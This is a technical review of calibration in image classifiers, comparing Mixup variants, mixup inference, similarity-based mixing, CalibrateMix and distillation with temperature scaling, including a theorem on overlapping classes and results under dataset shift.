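One-hot labels may preserve more information about difficulty than heavily smoothed ones, but standard training with them also seems to lose some of it. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that its ECE was lowest at about epoch 60 of 200. With further standard training, its confidence on the images it had been uncertain about at that point rose almost to the level of its confidence on the easy images.

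To find the cause, Wang and Zhang froze a trained network at different depths, trained a simple classifier on each layer's output and measured its scaled ECE. On CIFAR-100, this error fell through most of the network and then rose sharply in the last few layers. Those layers added little accuracy. In ResNet-18, going from layer 15 to layer 17 gained only 0.14 points on average. The last layers also discarded much more information about the input image. Wang and Zhang suggest that these layers compress the images so much that differences relevant to confidence are lost. They found the same rise with other training methods, so it isn't specific to soft labels. The evidence is a correlation, although freezing the top layers earlier in training did lower scaled ECE.

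### Recovering one image's output from two blends

In the ablations, soft labels were associated with better accuracy but worse ECE after temperature scaling than one-hot labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found a way to train on blended inputs and still use one-hot labels.

Take two images, a and b, and blend them twice, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. Assume that the network's output for a blend is the same blend of its outputs for the two images. If A and B are the unknown outputs for the unmixed images, and F₁ and F₂ are the outputs for the two blends, then

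F₁ = λ₁A + (1 − λ₁)B

F₂ = λ₂A + (1 − λ₂)B

To eliminate B, multiply the equation for F₁ by (1 − λ₂) and the equation for F₂ by (1 − λ₁), then subtract:

(1 − λ₂)F₁ − (1 − λ₁)F₂ = (λ₁ − λ₂)A

Dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ gives A, and eliminating A in the same way gives B:

A = [(1 − λ₂)F₁ − (1 − λ₁)F₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

B = [λ₁F₂ − λ₂F₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

(The paper prints the formula for B with F₁ and F₂ swapped.)

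For example, if the logit for "cat" is 5 on image a and −1 on image b, the blends with λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.3 have logits of 3.8 and 0.8. The formula for A gives (0.7 × 3.8 − 0.2 × 0.8)/0.5 = 5, which matches the logit on image a.

Real networks don't follow the assumption exactly, and the division magnifies any error. In the example, an error of 0.1 in F₁ changes A by 0.14. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the same error would change A by 0.55. The method therefore draws λ₁ from the upper half of the range and λ₂ from the lower half, and one version also requires them to differ by more than 0.5.

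The calculation uses logits because applying it to probabilities could give negative values. The assumption is therefore less likely to hold for an ordinary Mixup network, which learns to blend probabilities instead of logits.

Wang, Li and colleagues first tried using the formula at test time, a method they call mixup inference. They blended each test image with another random image, recovered the test image's output, and averaged the result over 15 repetitions. On networks trained with Mixup at α = 1, this lowered scaled ECE in 13 of 16 cases. For ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, scaled ECE fell from 3.52% to 1.67%, and accuracy rose slightly.

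The drawback of mixup inference is that it runs the network many times per image. The same compute could run a deep ensemble instead. Ensembles of Mixup-trained networks were more accurate than mixup inference, which had no consistent advantage over ordinary ensembles in scaled ECE.

### Training on the recovered outputs

Mixup inference in training does the calculation during training. For each pair of images, the program makes two blends, passes both through the network and recovers an output for each image. It then compares each output with that image's one-hot label. The network processes one input per label, as in standard training. The full version repeats the mixing and recovery after each block of the ResNet as well as at the end.

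With α = 1 and weights at least 0.5 apart, this version had a slightly lower average scaled ECE than standard training on all four datasets, by 0.53 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.1 or less on the others, which is too small to mean much. The gain in accuracy is more important. It came within 0.2 points of Mixup's average accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and beat both Mixup and standard training on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. It was also less sensitive to α. When α ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 in a test on two networks, a version without the 0.5 requirement had a lower scaled ECE than ordinary Mixup except with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

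A simpler version that recovers the outputs only at the last layer was less accurate, and on SVHN it was 1.55 points below standard training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from repeating the process inside the network, which is a larger change than replacing soft labels with one-hot ones.

The accuracy result did not fully hold up in Wang and Zhang's 2024 comparison. Mixup inference in training had a lower scaled ECE than Mixup in seven of eight tests but was less accurate in all eight. With ResNet-18, it reached 91.7% on SVHN, against 95.5% for standard training, and 49.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 54.1%. These figures look more like those of the simpler version, which may explain some of the difference. The method seems to correct Mixup's scaled ECE fairly reliably, but its effect on accuracy depends on the details.

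It also needs temperature scaling, because training on one-hot labels does nothing to limit the network's confidence. According to the 2023 appendix, its raw outputs are badly calibrated.

Some people use Mixup to avoid temperature scaling. *ADC-RANet* (2026) describes an image classifier for devices with little computing power. It can stop at one of several exits once its confidence is high enough, so an overconfident network stops too early and makes more mistakes. The designers chose Mixup because it improves calibration without any correction after training. Raw ECE is the relevant measure for such a system, and Mixup can be a sensible choice if α suits the network. But if labelled held-out images are available, the 2023 results suggest first trying standard training with a fitted temperature, perhaps one for each exit.

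## Overlapping classes, where temperature scaling fails

On the usual image benchmarks, standard training followed by temperature scaling was mostly better calibrated than Mixup. But a version of Mixup provably does better on some data with overlapping classes, where the same input could belong to more than one class. *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) described the problem with standard training, and *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2024) presented a revised analysis.

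### One temperature for two kinds of input

Suppose half of all inputs fall in a region shared by classes A and B, where 70% belong to A and 30% to B. The other half are unambiguous. A network that fits every training label memorizes the labels in the shared region, so near each training example there, it is almost certain of that example's class. On new inputs from the region, it therefore predicts A about 70% of the time and is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them.

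If the two logits differ by 10 everywhere, the network's confidence is above 99.9% on both halves. A temperature of 11.8 lowers it to 70%, which is correct near the memorized A examples. But it also lowers confidence to 70% on the unambiguous inputs, and gives B a probability of 70% near the memorized B examples, where the correct probability is 30%.

The network is right on 79% of all inputs, so fitting T on held-out data sets every confidence to 79%. The ECE is then 0, even though the confidence is wrong in both halves.

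For this reason the theorems use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of ECE. If πᵧ is the true probability of class y for some input and pᵧ is the predicted one, then

KL = Σᵧ πᵧ ln(πᵧ / pᵧ)

This is 0 only if the predicted probability is right for every class. Its average over inputs equals the expected cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the data, so ranking networks by either measure gives the same order.

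### Assumptions about the data and the network

The theorem covers k classes of roughly equal size. A fixed fraction of them overlap with other classes, each with at least one and at most a fixed number. Let q be the share of an overlapping class that lies in an overlap. The paper writes q as 1 − α, where α is unrelated to mixing strength. The examples of each class must be spread fairly evenly inside an overlap but can have any distribution outside it.

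In the simplest case, the inputs lie on a line, and each class is uniform over an interval of length 1. The classes come in pairs whose intervals overlap by a length q, and different pairs are far apart. Where two classes overlap, the correct prediction is 50% for each.

The network has to meet two conditions:

- On every training example, the correct logit exceeds all others by more than ln k, and the wrong logits stay within a constant of each other.
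- Around many of the training examples in each overlap, the logit of the example's own class hardly changes within a small neighbourhood.

Both conditions seem plausible for networks trained to zero training error. In a ResNeXt-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4, a gap far larger than ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For the second condition, Chidambaram and Ge trained five kinds of network on 5,000 images at a time and sampled random points around each training image. The predicted probability of the image's class stayed close to 1 for 20 to 30% of the distance to the nearest training image of another class, even with randomly assigned labels. Networks trained with Mixup at α = 1 did not show this.

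### The theorem and its proof

With N training examples and N much larger than k, the following holds with high probability. For any network that meets the conditions, the average KL divergence after temperature scaling is at least of the order of

(q − 1/k) × ln k

This holds even if T is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The bound rises with the overlap q and is vacuous when the classes do not overlap.

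The paper concludes that scaling is asymptotically no better than a random classifier, which gives every class a probability of 1/k. The random classifier's KL divergence is ln k on an unambiguous input and ln k − ln 2 on an input shared evenly by two classes. For a fixed q, the scaled network's error therefore grows at the same rate as the random classifier's as k increases.

On the line, the proof has four steps:

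1. Each overlapping class has about qN/k training examples in its shared stretch. The chance that an example of the rival class lies within k/(4N) of any one of them is at most one half. Many examples therefore have a neighbourhood to themselves, and together these neighbourhoods cover a fixed fraction of the stretch.
2. Within such a neighbourhood, the network still favours the memorized class, although the rival class is correct half the time.
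3. No temperature gives the rival more than a constant times 1/k. At T below 1, the memorized class leads by even more than ln k. At T above 1, the rival gains on the memorized class, but so do all the other wrong classes, because their logits are close to the rival's.
4. Whenever the rival is correct, the cross-entropy is therefore about ln k. Adding this up over all the overlaps gives a total of the order of q ln k, while the true ambiguity accounts for at most ln 2.

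The third step makes temperature scaling much worse with many classes than with two. In an example with 100 classes, the memorized class has a logit of 10 and the other 99, one of which is the true rival, each have a logit of 0. The best temperature for these ambiguous inputs alone is about 2.2. It gives the memorized class 50%, as it should, but it gives the rival only 0.5% and spreads the other 49.5% over 98 impossible classes.

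The KL divergence in this example is ½ ln 99 = 2.3, compared with ln 50 = 3.9 for the random classifier. "No better than random" thus refers to how fast the divergence grows with the number of classes, and the scaled network can still be considerably better than random at any given number of classes.

The third step holds at every temperature, so choosing a separate temperature for each input would not help either. Mattei and Loureiro list several methods that do this by having a second network output the temperature.

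The assumption that wrong logits are close together matters a lot here. A real network that has memorized a blurry picture as "cat" may well give "dog" a much larger logit than "truck". If the rival in the example had a logit of 8 instead of 0, a temperature of 1.5 would give it a probability of 19% and leave only 9% for the impossible classes. The theorem still applies if k is large enough, but 100 classes might be too few for it to matter.

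### Training on points between the examples

Ordinary Mixup blends two examples, so every blend lies on the line segment between them. In two or more dimensions, these segments fill no area or volume, so a network could in principle minimize the Mixup loss and still make arbitrary predictions almost everywhere.

Chidambaram and Ge close this gap with d-Mixup, where d is the number of input dimensions. It blends d + 1 examples and their labels, with random weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it blends three examples at a time, and the possible blends fill a triangle. It also leaves out combinations of examples that are too far apart or lie in nearly the same direction. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so each blend would need 3,073 images. The researchers call this unreasonable in practice and conjecture that two images are enough for real networks because of how such networks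 are structured.

Standard training specifies the network's output only at the training examples. d-Mixup also trains the network at points between them, and many blends can land on the same point. The loss there is lowest when the network predicts the average of the blends' labels, weighted by how likely each blend is. In the 70/30 example, this average is 70% A and 30% B if all the blended examples come from the shared region. The network therefore learns how common each class is in the area, instead of the label of the nearest example. The limit on distance keeps unrelated classes out of the average.

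For networks that nearly minimize this loss, the average KL divergence stays below a constant even without temperature scaling, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. The proof also assumes that classes that don't overlap are far apart, that the blends cover nearly all the data, and that the network isn't too certain on the few inputs the blends miss.

The guarantee is weaker than perfect calibration because it ensures that each overlapping class gets a substantial probability, but not that the probability is correct. Near the edge of the region where A and B overlap, for example, blending gives some of B's label to points where only A occurs, which makes the network underconfident there. Still, temperature scaling cannot reproduce this benefit, whereas it could reproduce everything Mixup did in the Gaussian model of *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*.

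### Experiments with Gaussian data and label noise

In their first experiment, Chidambaram and Ge used two Gaussian classes in a high-dimensional space to compare a standard network with temperature scaling to networks trained on blends of two, three and five examples. They moved the classes closer together by lowering a separation parameter from 0.25 to 0.05 and then 0.01. At 0.25, the standard network's most confident predictions were almost all correct. At 0.05, far fewer were correct, but the network remained just as confident, so its calibration became much worse.

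They then added label noise to three image datasets to create overlap. The table gives the average ECE over five runs, in percent.

| Dataset and label noise | Standard | Standard, scaled | Mixup | Mixup, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 23.2 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 36.4 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 56.4 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 45.5 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
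| CIFAR-100, 25% | 51.2 | 48.9 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 61.0 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| SVHN, none | 7.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| SVHN, 25% | 21.4 | 20.7 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| SVHN, 50% | 48.8 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

Mixup looks far better everywhere in the table except on SVHN without noise. But the table also shows almost no effect from temperature scaling, which is suspicious because temperature scaling removed most of the standard networks' ECE in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*.

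The cross-entropies reported with these results suggest that the temperatures were badly fitted. A very high temperature gives every class the same probability, so the cross-entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 with ten classes and ln 100 = 4.61 with 100. The best temperature can't do worse than that on the data used to fit it, and should do about as well on similar test data. It should also be easy to find, because Mattei and Loureiro prove that the cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T. Yet after temperature scaling, the standard networks had a cross-entropy of 5.95 on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and 5.50 on CIFAR-100 with none. Their cross-entropy was worse than that of uniform guessing in six of the nine settings.

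In all nine settings, temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy by about 9%. A temperature of 1.1 would have roughly that effect on a very overconfident network, so the fitted temperature may have barely moved from its starting value. Chidambaram and Ge suggest that a larger temperature would have improved ECE but worsened the cross-entropy. They can't be right about the cross-entropy in the six settings where it was above that of uniform guessing.

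The table is still good evidence that Mixup greatly reduces overconfidence in networks trained to zero error without other regularization, but it is little evidence that temperature scaling could not have done the same. The standard networks' high ECE is also partly due to how they were trained. According to the paper's appendix, earlier studies used weight decay and ordinary data augmentation, such as random cropping, while these networks were trained without either.

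Label noise is also an imperfect substitute for overlap. If the wrong labels are drawn at random from all the classes, each class overlaps with every other, whereas the theorem allows overlap with only a limited number of classes. The correct prediction then spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, as a high temperature does.

### How ambiguous ordinary benchmarks are

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset that measures the ambiguity of the CIFAR-10 test images using about 51 human judgements of each. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that the most popular label received 95.4% of the votes on average. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports that the average entropy of the votes was 0.147, compared with 0.693 for an even split between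 two classes.

Even these figures probably overstate the ambiguity. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the people who voted saw the shrunken 32 × 32 images, while the original labels in effect describe the full-size photographs. A vision transformer had an error rate of 0.05% on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, so hardly any of those images can be ambiguous. Because the classes overlap so little, the theorem's bound is almost uninformative for CIFAR-10.

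*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared a temperature fitted to one-hot labels with one fitted to the distribution of human answers. Measured against the human answers, the one-hot temperature gave a Brier score that was worse by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI is a much more ambiguous language task, with 100 judgements per sentence pair about whether one sentence follows from the other. This shows that one-hot labels can lead to the wrong temperature when people disagree. The comparison doesn't test the theorem, because both methods used a single temperature and ChaosNLI has only three classes.

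The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the finding that Mixup is usually worse after scaling. That finding comes from regularized networks trained on images with nearly certain labels, while the theorem is about networks that memorize ambiguous data. The two also use different measures. In the 2023 benchmark, Mixup compared more favorably on cross-entropy, which ranks networks in the same order as KL divergence, but only on CIFAR and not on Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100.

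The theorem is a reason to test Mixup against a properly fitted temperature on ambiguous data, but not to assume that Mixup will do better. Another option is to collect several human labels per image, which softens the labels only where people disagree, whereas Mixup softens them for clear and ambiguous images alike. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the human votes, cross-entropy on other CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Confidence dropped sharply on wrong predictions and only slightly on correct ones.

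## Choosing which images to mix and how strongly

Ordinary Mixup picks each image's partner at random and draws λ from the same distribution for every pair, however similar the two images are. Several later methods adapt the mixing to the images. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, it depends on how similar the two images are.

The argument for this extends the idea of manifold intrusion. A blend may look most like one class while its label gives the highest probability to another. The researchers call such a label noisy and prove that the probability of a noisy label is at least min(λ, 1 − λ) × W/R, where W is a distance between the distributions of the two classes and R is the largest distance between any two inputs. The bound rises as the blend becomes more even and as the classes get farther apart.

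They also tested a ResNet-18 from standard training on 10,000 blends of test images, because a rising lower bound doesn't prove that the probability itself rises. The further apart the two images were, the less often the network predicted the class of either one.

### Mixing only near or only far pairs

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained ResNet-34 networks on mixes of only the nearest pairs in each batch, or only the farthest. The table lists accuracy, raw ECE and scaled ECE, in percent.

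| Pairs mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.69; 3.65, 0.82 | 73.47; 13.0, 2.54 |
| Nearest 10% | 95.70; 1.58, 0.99 | 75.40; 4.72, 3.48 |
| Farthest 10% | 95.58; 2.72, 1.86 | 77.30; 3.55, 1.92 |
| Nearest 50% | 95.88; 3.04, 1.56 | 77.66; 3.40, 1.85 |
| Farthest 50% | 95.58; 4.55, 1.67 | 78.74; 4.32, 2.52 |
| Nearest 90% | 96.31; 3.71, 1.10 | 79.24; 6.02, 1.99 |
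| Farthest 90% | 96.28; 4.38, 1.13 | 79.14; 5.32, 2.23 |
| All (Mixup, α = 1) | 95.97; 12.3, 1.36 | 78.11; 11.9, 2.49 |

On CIFAR-10, near pairs gave a lower ECE than far pairs at all five shares tested, both before and after temperature scaling, although most of the gaps after scaling were only about 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, near pairs had the lower raw ECE at two of the five shares and the lower scaled ECE at three, and raw ECE often varied by a point or more between runs.

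Mixing only the nearest tenth of possible pairs still improved accuracy over standard training by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. The researchers' conclusion that accuracy improves only if Mixup can use at least half of the pairs is therefore slightly too strong, though it did take roughly half to keep most of Mixup's full gain.

In the table, leaving out the farthest tenth of pairs and leaving out the nearest tenth both cut raw ECE on CIFAR-10 from 12.3% to about 4%. Distance can't explain most of that drop, so the restricted versions probably differed from ordinary Mixup in some other way too.

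### From distance to mixing strength

Discarding pairs costs variety, so the proposed method keeps them all and varies the mixing strength. It first computes each image's embedding, the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. For a pair of images, let d be the squared distance between their embeddings, divided by the average for the pairs in the batch. The method then sets

τ = τ_max × exp(−(d − 1) / (2τ_std²))

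and draws λ from Beta(τ, τ). So τ does the job of α, but each pair has its own. The constant τ_max sets the overall strength, and τ_std sets how sharply the strength responds to distance (a smaller value means more sharply).

With the usual settings for the smaller datasets, τ_max = 1 and τ_std = 0.25, the rule gives:

| Relative squared distance d | τ | Typical blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.6 | λ nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6 |
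| 1 | 1 | every λ equally likely |
| 1.5 | 0.018 | λ between 0.1 and 0.9 only about 4% of the time |

The program draws a uniform random number and converts it with the inverse cumulative distribution function of the Beta distribution. A draw of 0.3 becomes λ = 0.475 for the near pair, stays at 0.3 for the average pair, and becomes almost 0 for the far pair, which leaves one image almost unmixed.

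Computing the embeddings takes an extra pass through the network. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR, an epoch with this method took 28 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary Mixup and 46 for mixup inference in training, the remedy from the 2023 study.

### Results before and after temperature scaling

The main comparison used ResNet-101 networks, with ordinary Mixup at α = 0.2. The table lists raw ECE, then scaled ECE, in percent.

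| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.30, 0.58 | 14.33, 1.82 | 4.03, 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20, 1.47 | 5.77, 2.58 | 5.49, 1.93 |
| Mixup inference in training | 2.30, 0.93 | 9.55, 2.39 | 7.86, 1.52 |
| Similarity-based Mixup | 2.20, 0.47 | 2.23, 1.11 | 3.04, 1.06 |

Ordinary Mixup again did worse than standard training after scaling. The similarity-based version did better than standard training on all three datasets and was 1.1 to 3.9 points more accurate. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 is doubtful, though, because standard training had a lower adaptive ECE there after scaling, 0.63% against 0.98%. The similarity-based version kept its lead on the other two datasets by that measure. RegMixup, which trains on mixed and unmixed images together, had the lowest scaled ECE on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.84%.

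The rule barely mixes distant pairs, so it might help simply by softening fewer labels, which a smaller α would also do. The ResNet-34 results allow a rough check. With τ_std = 0.2, the similarity-based version had a raw ECE of 1.81% on CIFAR-10 and 2.72% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary Mixup at α = 0.1 came close, with 2.02% and 3.06%, but its accuracy was 0.9 and 2.1 points lower. After scaling, the similarity-based version had clearly better ECE on CIFAR-100 (1.31% against 2.54%) and slightly worse ECE on CIFAR-10 (1.35% against 1.13%). Less softening could therefore explain much of the improvement in raw ECE, while the better accuracy seems to depend on the distance rule.

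The best τ_std depends on the measure. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 increased raw ECE from 1.81% to 3.04% but reduced scaled ECE from 1.35% to 0.53%.

Mixing within classes may also contribute to the rule's effect on calibration, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Images of one class tend to have similar embeddings, so the rule mixes them strongly, and a blend of two cats keeps the one-hot label "cat". When the researchers instead measured distance between raw pixels, which is a poorer guide to class, scaled ECE was about as good, at 0.41–0.74% on CIFAR-10 and 1.35–1.53% on CIFAR-100.

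A much cruder rule, which used one mixing strength for pairs closer than average and another for the rest, also worked fairly well. With a strength of 5 for the closer pairs and 0.1 for the distant ones, a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 1.32% before temperature scaling and 0.69% after. Raising the strength for distant pairs to 0.5 increased ECE to 6.68% before scaling but lowered it to 0.56% after. This suggests that mixing distant pairs more heavily mostly caused underconfidence that temperature scaling can correct.

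For ImageNet, the researchers report ECE only without temperature scaling. With a ResNet-50, ECE was 4.12% for standard training, 1.80% for Mixup and 1.46% for the similarity-based version. With a small vision transformer, the figures were 9.03%, 5.81% and 3.89%.

### Pairing easy and hard images when labels are scarce

*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs images by difficulty. It addresses semi-supervised learning, where most training images have only pseudo-labels generated by the network itself. FixMatch, a popular semi-supervised method, trains only on pseudo-labels above a high confidence threshold, but on CIFAR-100 fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with over 90% confidence were correct. Mixing two images with wrong pseudo-labels would spread such errors.

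CalibrateMix therefore always mixes a labelled image with a pseudo-labelled one:

1. For each image, track the margin, which is the logit of its label or pseudo-label minus the largest other logit, averaged over training.
2. Split the labelled images in each batch at their median margin into easy and hard ones, and do the same for the pseudo-labelled images.
3. Pair easy labelled images with hard pseudo-labelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy pseudo-labelled ones. Choose each partner at random from the most dissimilar candidates.
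4. Train on these blends in addition to the unmixed images.

The table gives raw ECE in percent, with 25 labels per class on CIFAR and labels for 10% of the images on ImageNet. Rahman and colleagues added their method to FixMatch and two of its variants, FlexMatch and SoftMatch. FlexMatch adjusts the threshold for each class, and SoftMatch gives pseudo-labels different weights.

| Base method | CIFAR-10: no mixing, random, CalibrateMix | CIFAR-100: no mixing, random, CalibrateMix | ImageNet: no mixing, CalibrateMix |
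|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 2.85, 3.19, 1.97 | 21.19, 14.78, 12.68 | 9.44, 8.45 |
| FlexMatch | 2.92, 3.57, 2.94 | 29.54, 26.72, 28.23 | 10.45, 9.76 |
| SoftMatch | 2.95, 2.17, 2.09 | 19.58, 14.12, 13.90 | 9.88, 7.56 |

Random mixing lowered ECE with all three base methods on CIFAR-100, and for FixMatch and SoftMatch it accounted for most of the improvement. It was therefore less harmful than the argument about wrong pseudo-labels suggests. With only four labels per class, however, it raised FixMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 35.9% to 38.1%.

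Unguided mixing did worst in an ablation with SoftMatch and four labels per class. It also mixed images within the labelled set and within the pseudo-labelled set. Without a warm-up period before mixing, the network got 87% of CIFAR-100 test images wrong, compared with 37% for plain SoftMatch. Its raw ECE was 16.5%, lower than CalibrateMix's 23.1%, because a network that is usually wrong can still be fairly well calibrated if its confidence is low. With a warm-up, the error rate was 41.5% and the raw ECE was 30.6%, both worse than without mixing.

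The evidence for preferring dissimilar partners, which seems to contradict the similarity-based method, is weak. Dropping this preference raised raw ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 23.1% to 23.3%. On STL-10, ECE rose from 12.4% to 16.8%, but the latter figure had a standard deviation of 4 points over three runs. These networks were also so overconfident that almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. Without ECE after temperature scaling, it is hard to tell whether CalibrateMix does more than temperature scaling would.

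### Distillation with Mixup

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Training divides both networks' logits by a distillation temperature T. Raising T spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, T is applied during training and isn't fitted to correct confidence.

Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, fed blended images to both the teacher and the student, with every λ equally likely. They used four teachers trained without Mixup and a small MobileNetV2 as the student. On CIFAR, the student learned only from the teacher's predictions for the blends, not from the mixed labels. On ImageNet, they also included a label term with a small weight.

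They claim that adding Mixup lowers ECE at every distillation temperature. The table gives the students' raw ECE on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Teacher | No Mixup, T = 2 | Mixup, T = 2 | Mixup, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

The claim fails for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Mixup gave a higher ECE at every fixed temperature from 2 to 10. This teacher and its student were both underconfident, so lowering confidence further could only worsen calibration. The other students were overconfident at T = 2. The comparison is also incomplete because Medina and colleagues ran distillation without Mixup only at T = 2.

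They also report that distillation with Mixup cut the student's raw ECE from 10.7% to between 0.5% and 1.3% on CIFAR-10. The 10.7% figure can't be right, because the student trained without a teacher had an accuracy of 96.4% and an average confidence of 98.6%, which limit ECE to about 5%. On ImageNet, the corresponding student's confidence was 15.9 points above its accuracy, so its ECE must be at least 15.9%, but the paper gives 12.7%. With Mixup and distillation, the ImageNet students had raw ECEs of 3.8% to 4.6% with three teachers and 19.4% with ConvNeXt-Tiny as the teacher.

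The CIFAR-100 figures in the table are consistent with the reported accuracy and confidence. The student trained without a teacher had a raw ECE of 14.2% on CIFAR-100. With ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, distillation alone reduced this by about 10 percentage points, and adding Mixup reduced it by another 2.

### Whether a low ECE requires soft labels

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* also reports ResNet-34 runs that mixed the images but kept one-hot labels. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, ECE was 1.92% before temperature scaling and 0.60% after, lower than for both standard training (3.65% and 0.82%) and full Mixup (12.3% and 1.36%). A low ECE therefore doesn't require soft labels, even before temperature scaling.

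Mixed labels improved raw ECE on CIFAR-100. With one-hot labels, it was between 8.1% and 10.5% across three values of α, while full Mixup reached 3.1% at α = 0.1. After scaling, the one-hot versions again had lower ECE than full Mixup (1.9–2.4% against 2.5–2.7%), but they were less accurate at every α. The 2023 ablations showed the same trade-off.

Results from newer mixing methods are less informative because these methods combine one-hot and softened labels. In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) blend patches of an image with fractal patterns and mix them back into the same image, so the label can stay one-hot. They report an ECE of 2.8% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the lowest in their comparison, and don't mention temperature scaling. But their full system also switches at random to ordinary Mixup, CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels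 by area) or a related method, all of which soften labels. It isn't clear which version produced the 2.8%. They also took the results for competing methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them.

In *MergeMix*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) use a vision transformer's attention to choose which parts of two images to combine. Their training loss has one term for the mixed image with its soft label and another for the unmixed image with its one-hot label. On CIFAR-100, they report ECEs of 6.7% and 9.7% for two small transformers, again without mentioning temperature scaling. These were the best results among the mixing methods designed for transformers, but they can't be compared directly with the 2.8% for S²-FracMix, because the networks and training schedules differ.

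## Calibration under image corruption and real dataset shift

Most of the results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. In use, cameras get noisy, weather changes and hospitals buy new scanners. Mixup's calibration often looks much better under these conditions than on clean images, even when Mixup has made the network underconfident. Part of this advantage arises because the underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that the shift causes, and the advantage often shrinks or disappears after temperature scaling is applied to each network.

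### How underconfidence can offset corruption

As images get noisier or blurrier, a network makes more mistakes, but its confidence usually falls less than its accuracy because training on clean images doesn't teach it how much to lower its confidence on corrupted ones. A network that is overconfident on clean images therefore becomes more overconfident as corruption gets worse, while one that is underconfident first becomes better calibrated, then overconfident.

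The table gives made-up figures for two networks with the same accuracy. The Mixup network's confidence is always 13 points lower than the standard network's. The gap is confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a negative gap means underconfidence.

| Corruption severity | Accuracy | Standard: confidence, gap | Mixup: confidence, gap | Either network after temperature scaling: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
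| None | 95% | 98%, +3 | 85%, −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 96%, +6 | 83%, −7 | +3 |
| 2 | 84% | 93%, +9 | 80%, −4 | +6 |
| 3 | 76% | 89%, +13 | 76%, 0 | +10 |
| 4 | 66% | 84%, +18 | 71%, +5 | +15 |
| 5 | 54% | 78%, +24 | 65%, +11 | +21 |

Underconfidence from Mixup and overconfidence from corruption cancel only at severity 3. The Mixup network is underconfident on milder corruption and overconfident on worse corruption. If stronger mixing lowered its confidence by another 5 points, the two errors would cancel at severity 4 instead.

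Corruption benchmarks usually report an average over all severities, which hides this pattern. If we take the size of the gap as the ECE, the average over the five severities is 14% for the standard network and 5.4% for the Mixup network, even though the Mixup network is worse calibrated on clean images.

The last column assumes, for simplicity, that a temperature fitted on clean images moves a network's average confidence by the same number of points at every severity. Temperature scaling then lowers the standard network's confidence by 3 points and raises the Mixup network's by 10, and the two become identical. For the Mixup network to stay better calibrated after scaling, its accuracy has to fall more slowly than the standard network's as corruption worsens, or its confidence has to fall faster.

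### A temperature fitted on clean images

The finding that a temperature fitted on clean data does not carry over to shifted data goes back to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 distorted versions of its test set (16 kinds of distortion at five intensities). With temperature scaling, ECE was low on mildly distorted images but rose sharply as the distortion grew.

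Temperature scaling fitted on clean data still helped a good deal under shift compared with no correction, but other methods did better. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, nearly every method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

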